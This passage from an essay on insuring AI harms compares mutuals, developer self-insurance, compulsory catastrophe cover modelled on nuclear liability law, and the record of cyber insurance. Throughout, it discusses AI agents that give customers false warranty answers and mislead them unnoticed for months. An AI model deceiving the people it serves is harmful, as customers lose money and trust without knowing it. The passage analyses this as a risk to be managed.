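Retailers could instead form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. But if they all use the same models, a bad update hits every member at once, and the mutual has no outside shareholders to absorb the loss. A mutual would be more useful for prevention, since the first member to notice a problem could warn the rest.

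### Developers' own cover

A developer could promise to reimburse retailers for losses from a faulty update. This would give the company that can test and withdraw an update a strong reason to do so, but it would also put the whole $9 billion loss on that one company. Trout reports that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so any of them could pay. A small developer's promise would be worth little because it couldn't pay.

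Large companies often insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had discussed setting one up. It also reported that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay only about 3% of a $9 billion loss.

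When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that its insurance policies might not be enough for the scale of harm AI could cause, and that perhaps no single insurer could cover it (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Its insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and it has given some indemnities, which are promises to cover other people's losses, without a cap (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). A cyber insurance executive at Liberty called the warning "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*).

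The warning is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, because companies list every serious risk in such filings to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. The settlement is more informative because it shows that a leading developer has already faced a liability its insurers wouldn't fully cover, and that it had enough money to pay anyway.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

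Governments could require AI companies to buy insurance. Trout argues that a broad requirement covering many developers and deployers, with limits of about $100 million, would achieve little, because insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes and wait for claims data instead of studying the risk. Trout would require cover only from the few developers with the most advanced models, and only for specified catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover and couldn't use a captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it insures.

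Trout doesn't expect private insurers to sell policies that large by choice. Insurers told him that even a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year, and he expects them to stop offering cover well below $2 billion. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers cover them jointly if the developers refused.

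The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. No insurer would cover the first commercial plants alone, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Plant operators had to buy $60 million of private insurance, the government promised up to $500 million more, and the Act capped liability at the total. Congress later phased out the government's promise because, according to Trout, it worried that operators would rely on public money. Now, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator has to contribute.

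A similar scheme for AI would give each developer a reason to watch the others. But the United States has only a handful of leading AI developers, compared with over 90 reactors to share the cost of a nuclear accident, so each developer would have to contribute much more. Tran (2026) also asks in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* why the public should underwrite private technology that doesn't clearly provide a public good.

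Tran considers chatbot errors suitable for ordinary private insurance because the victims and their losses are relatively easy to identify and measure. That is only partly true of deception, since many misled customers never find out. This makes their losses hard to discover, but it doesn't make them too large to insure, and a government guarantee wouldn't make them easier to discover. The main options compare as follows.

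| Response | Many small deception losses | Rare catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Limits and reinsurance | Suitable, if reinsurers also have unrelated business | Leave much of the loss unpaid |
| Retailers' mutual | Useful for warnings, but poor at spreading a shared failure | Too small |
| Developers' mutual | Mostly unnecessary | Suitable, if it can inspect its members |
| Developer's self-insurance | Suitable for a rich developer | Fails if the loss exceeds the developer's assets |
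| Compulsory insurance | Mainly ensures that small companies can pay | Suitable, if limits are high and exclusions few |
| Government backstop | Unnecessary | Needed for losses beyond private capacity |

Governments may also intervene for economic reasons. Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that public policy could help build an American AI insurance market that speeds up adoption.

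### When do insurers make their customers safer?

Insurance usually gives policyholders less reason to be careful, but sometimes an insurer's demands more than make up for this. Trout calls the result a "net regulatory effect". This effect can occur only if companies were taking too little care to begin with and the insurer can change what they do.

Car insurers are one of his best examples. They paid for a research institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its premiums based on what it finds. Insurance against leaks from underground storage tanks seems to have made leaks less common, but insurance against frequent, minor pollution has sometimes made companies more careless. Kidnap insurance could encourage kidnappers to expect larger ransoms,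 but Trout credits the small number of insurers in that market with limiting the problem.

Terrorism insurance is a cautionary example. Insurers hadn't anticipated an attack like that of September 11, 2001, and affordable terrorism cover disappeared afterwards. The US government then agreed to reinsure them but didn't charge according to risk, and Trout cites evidence that this made insurers less careful.

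Trout concludes that insurers reduce harm most when:

- they cover a few large companies, with limits high enough to justify inspections;
- they specialise in the risk, and rivals can't easily take the clients they have made safer;
- liability is clear and strict, so that legal manoeuvres do little to reduce claims;
- the law and the technology change slowly enough for them to learn which precautions work.

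The retailer's policy meets almost none of these conditions. An insurer that collects $30,000 a year from a shop won't send an engineer to examine the shop's AI agent, and the agent may be running on a different model before the policy ends.

Trout classes minor harm from an AI's bad advice as a small, frequent product accident. He expects insurers to make little difference to such accidents because customers already punish bad products. That reasoning is weaker for deception, since Trout accepts that companies tend to be too careless when customers can't judge a product's safety. Insurers therefore have more carelessness to correct than his category suggests, but they have little reason to spend money correcting it one shop at a time.

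Trout's pessimism about small losses is more credible because it goes against the interest of his employer, AIUC. His case for compulsory catastrophe cover deserves more scrutiny because a company like AIUC could benefit from such a requirement.

Developers fit the conditions much better than retailers. There are few of them, and one inspection of a model update could protect customers at thousands of shops. But a developer's insurer will look for false warranty answers only if the developer has to pay for the losses they cause, and under current law developers rarely do. A contract that made the developer reimburse retailers for those losses would give the insurer a reason to look, even if customers could still sue only the retailer.

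### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and its record on prevention is discouraging. Trout discusses criticism from Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers struggle to judge how secure a company is and set premiums largely by its size and industry. Some insurers also reduced claims by hiring lawyers who kept damaging information hidden, which did not improve security and may have made it worse. An insurer covering a retailer's AI agent could similarly recommend a longer disclaimer and shorter storage of chat logs, which would reduce claims without reducing the number of people the agent misleads.

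Trout replies that an insurer doesn't need to measure a risk precisely to demand an obvious precaution. Cyber insurers often require multi-factor authentication, which makes users confirm their identity a second way at login. A retailer's insurer could likewise refuse to cover any agent that doesn't quote the warranty before it answers. Even a crude premium based on the number of conversations would discourage a retailer from using its agent for questions the agent handles badly.

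Cyber insurers have been better at staying solvent. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 caused insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums in claims. Trout takes this as a sign that they had priced the risk well, but much of the NotPetya loss fell on property policies, including a $1.4 billion claim by the drug company Merck, so it did not appear in the cyber insurers' results. Most cyber policies also have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe, which protects insurers by leaving losses with their customers.

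The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 is the closest precedent for a bad model update. The security company's faulty update crashed computers around the world and cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Early reports suggest that premiums barely changed, which is encouraging, but the crashes were obvious at once and CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours. An agent that gives false warranty answers seems to be working normally, so losses could build up for months before any retailer or insurer noticed.
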